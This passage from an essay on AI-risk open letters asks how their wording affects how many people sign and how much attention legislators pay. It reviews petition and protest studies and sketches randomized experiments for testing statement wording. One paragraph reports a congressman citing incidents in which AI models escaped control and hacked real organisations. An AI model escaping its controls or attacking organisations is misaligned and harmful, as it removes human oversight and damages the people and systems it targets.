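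### Petitions, protests and legislators

Researchers have studied the wording of petitions more closely than that of expert letters. *E-petition popularity* (2016), by Loni Hagen and colleagues, analysed petitions on We the People, a website where Americans could petition the White House. The study used software to measure features of each text and compared them with the number of signatures. Petitions with more extreme language tended to get fewer signatures, as did those that named many people, places or organisations. Petitions on familiar topics or major events got more.

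These findings lend some support to using a short text in plain language, but less than they seem to. Software that detects extreme language measures the strength of the words, and someone can demand a complete ban in a calm sentence, as the organisers of the superintelligence statement did. Hagen and colleagues also studied existing petitions, and those that mention many names may concern obscure local disputes, which would have attracted few signatures in any style. Personally invited experts will probably read more carefully than visitors to a website, so an awkward clause may deter more of them from signing.

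A long list of names helps only if somebody in power pays attention to it. In *Loud and Clear* (2017), Magali Fassiotto and Sarah Soule examined the historical record of protests and found that those with clearer messages received more attention from Congress. That favours letters with one main point over lists of demands. It does not settle whether the point should be a priority or a policy, because "extinction is a global priority" and "prohibit superintelligence" are both clear. Attention may also partly produce clarity, if movements find it easier to agree on a message when politicians are already interested in their cause. More attention from Congress does not necessarily lead to legislation.

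In an experiment for *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed elected Belgian officials television news reports about a demonstration. They varied how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. Numbers and unity had the greatest influence on how important the officials thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. The officials' existing views still mattered a great deal.

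An organiser may have to trade numbers for unity. A vague statement attracts more signers, but they may contradict one another when journalists question them, as Russell and Tegmark did over whether they were asking for a ban. A more specific text would have fewer signers, who could all give the same answer. Wouters and Walgrave did not test that trade-off with letters. Politicians may also care about the size of a crowd because crowds vote, while a few hundred scientists matter mainly for what they know, so unity could be more valuable than numbers for scientists.

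One American legislator's response partly fits the Belgian findings. A week after *Pacing the Frontier* was published, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and mentioned its more than 1,300 signers (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). But he began with the incidents in which AI models had escaped and hacked real organisations, and concluded that the country needed "clear, mandatory rules", which the letter had not asked for. He might have reached the same conclusion without the letter.

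The record of results since 2023 is just as ambiguous. The Decoder judged that the pause letter had no impact on the industry's pace. In 2026, two members of Congress proposed a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Organisers had already demanded both, but by then AI companies had also given the members several new reasons to propose them. A stronger demand can be followed by a stronger bill without causing it, if both become popular for the same reason.

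### An experiment that would isolate the wording

An organiser could measure how much a clause reduces support by randomly assigning similar people different texts to sign. She would send each AI researcher on a list one version, on the same day and with the same covering letter and well-known first signers, who would need to have agreed to every version. One version might say only that the risk deserves priority. The second would add a request for ways to slow AI development, and the third would add a conditional prohibition. She could also write "extinction" in half of the invitations and "loss of human control" in the rest, to separate the effect of frightening words from that of demands.

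The researchers would have to believe that she would publish their names, because people agree to more in an anonymous survey than in public. She would have to publish each name only under the text that person signed. Colleagues who compared invitations would spoil the experiment, so it would be safer to send everyone in a department the same version, but she would then need more people.

If 30% of researchers would sign the general text and 20% the specific one, an experiment would need about 290 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming they decide independently. Detecting a drop from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 per version. AI Impacts got 2,778 researchers to answer its survey in 2023, so a large enough group exists.

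A second experiment could measure influence by sending each legislator's office one of the finished statements, chosen at random, and telling only half the offices how many people had signed it. The organiser would then count how many offices asked for a meeting, raised the subject at a hearing or supported a bill. If the specific text got more responses among offices that weren't told the number of signers, its wording would have had an effect separate from that number.

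Neither experiment would work for the three or four chief executives whose names make headlines, because there are too few of them to divide into groups. Organisers could still learn something about them by recording who saw each draft, who refused to sign it and which words they wanted to change. Whoever drafted *Pacing the Frontier* presumably knows which versions Amodei would not have signed.
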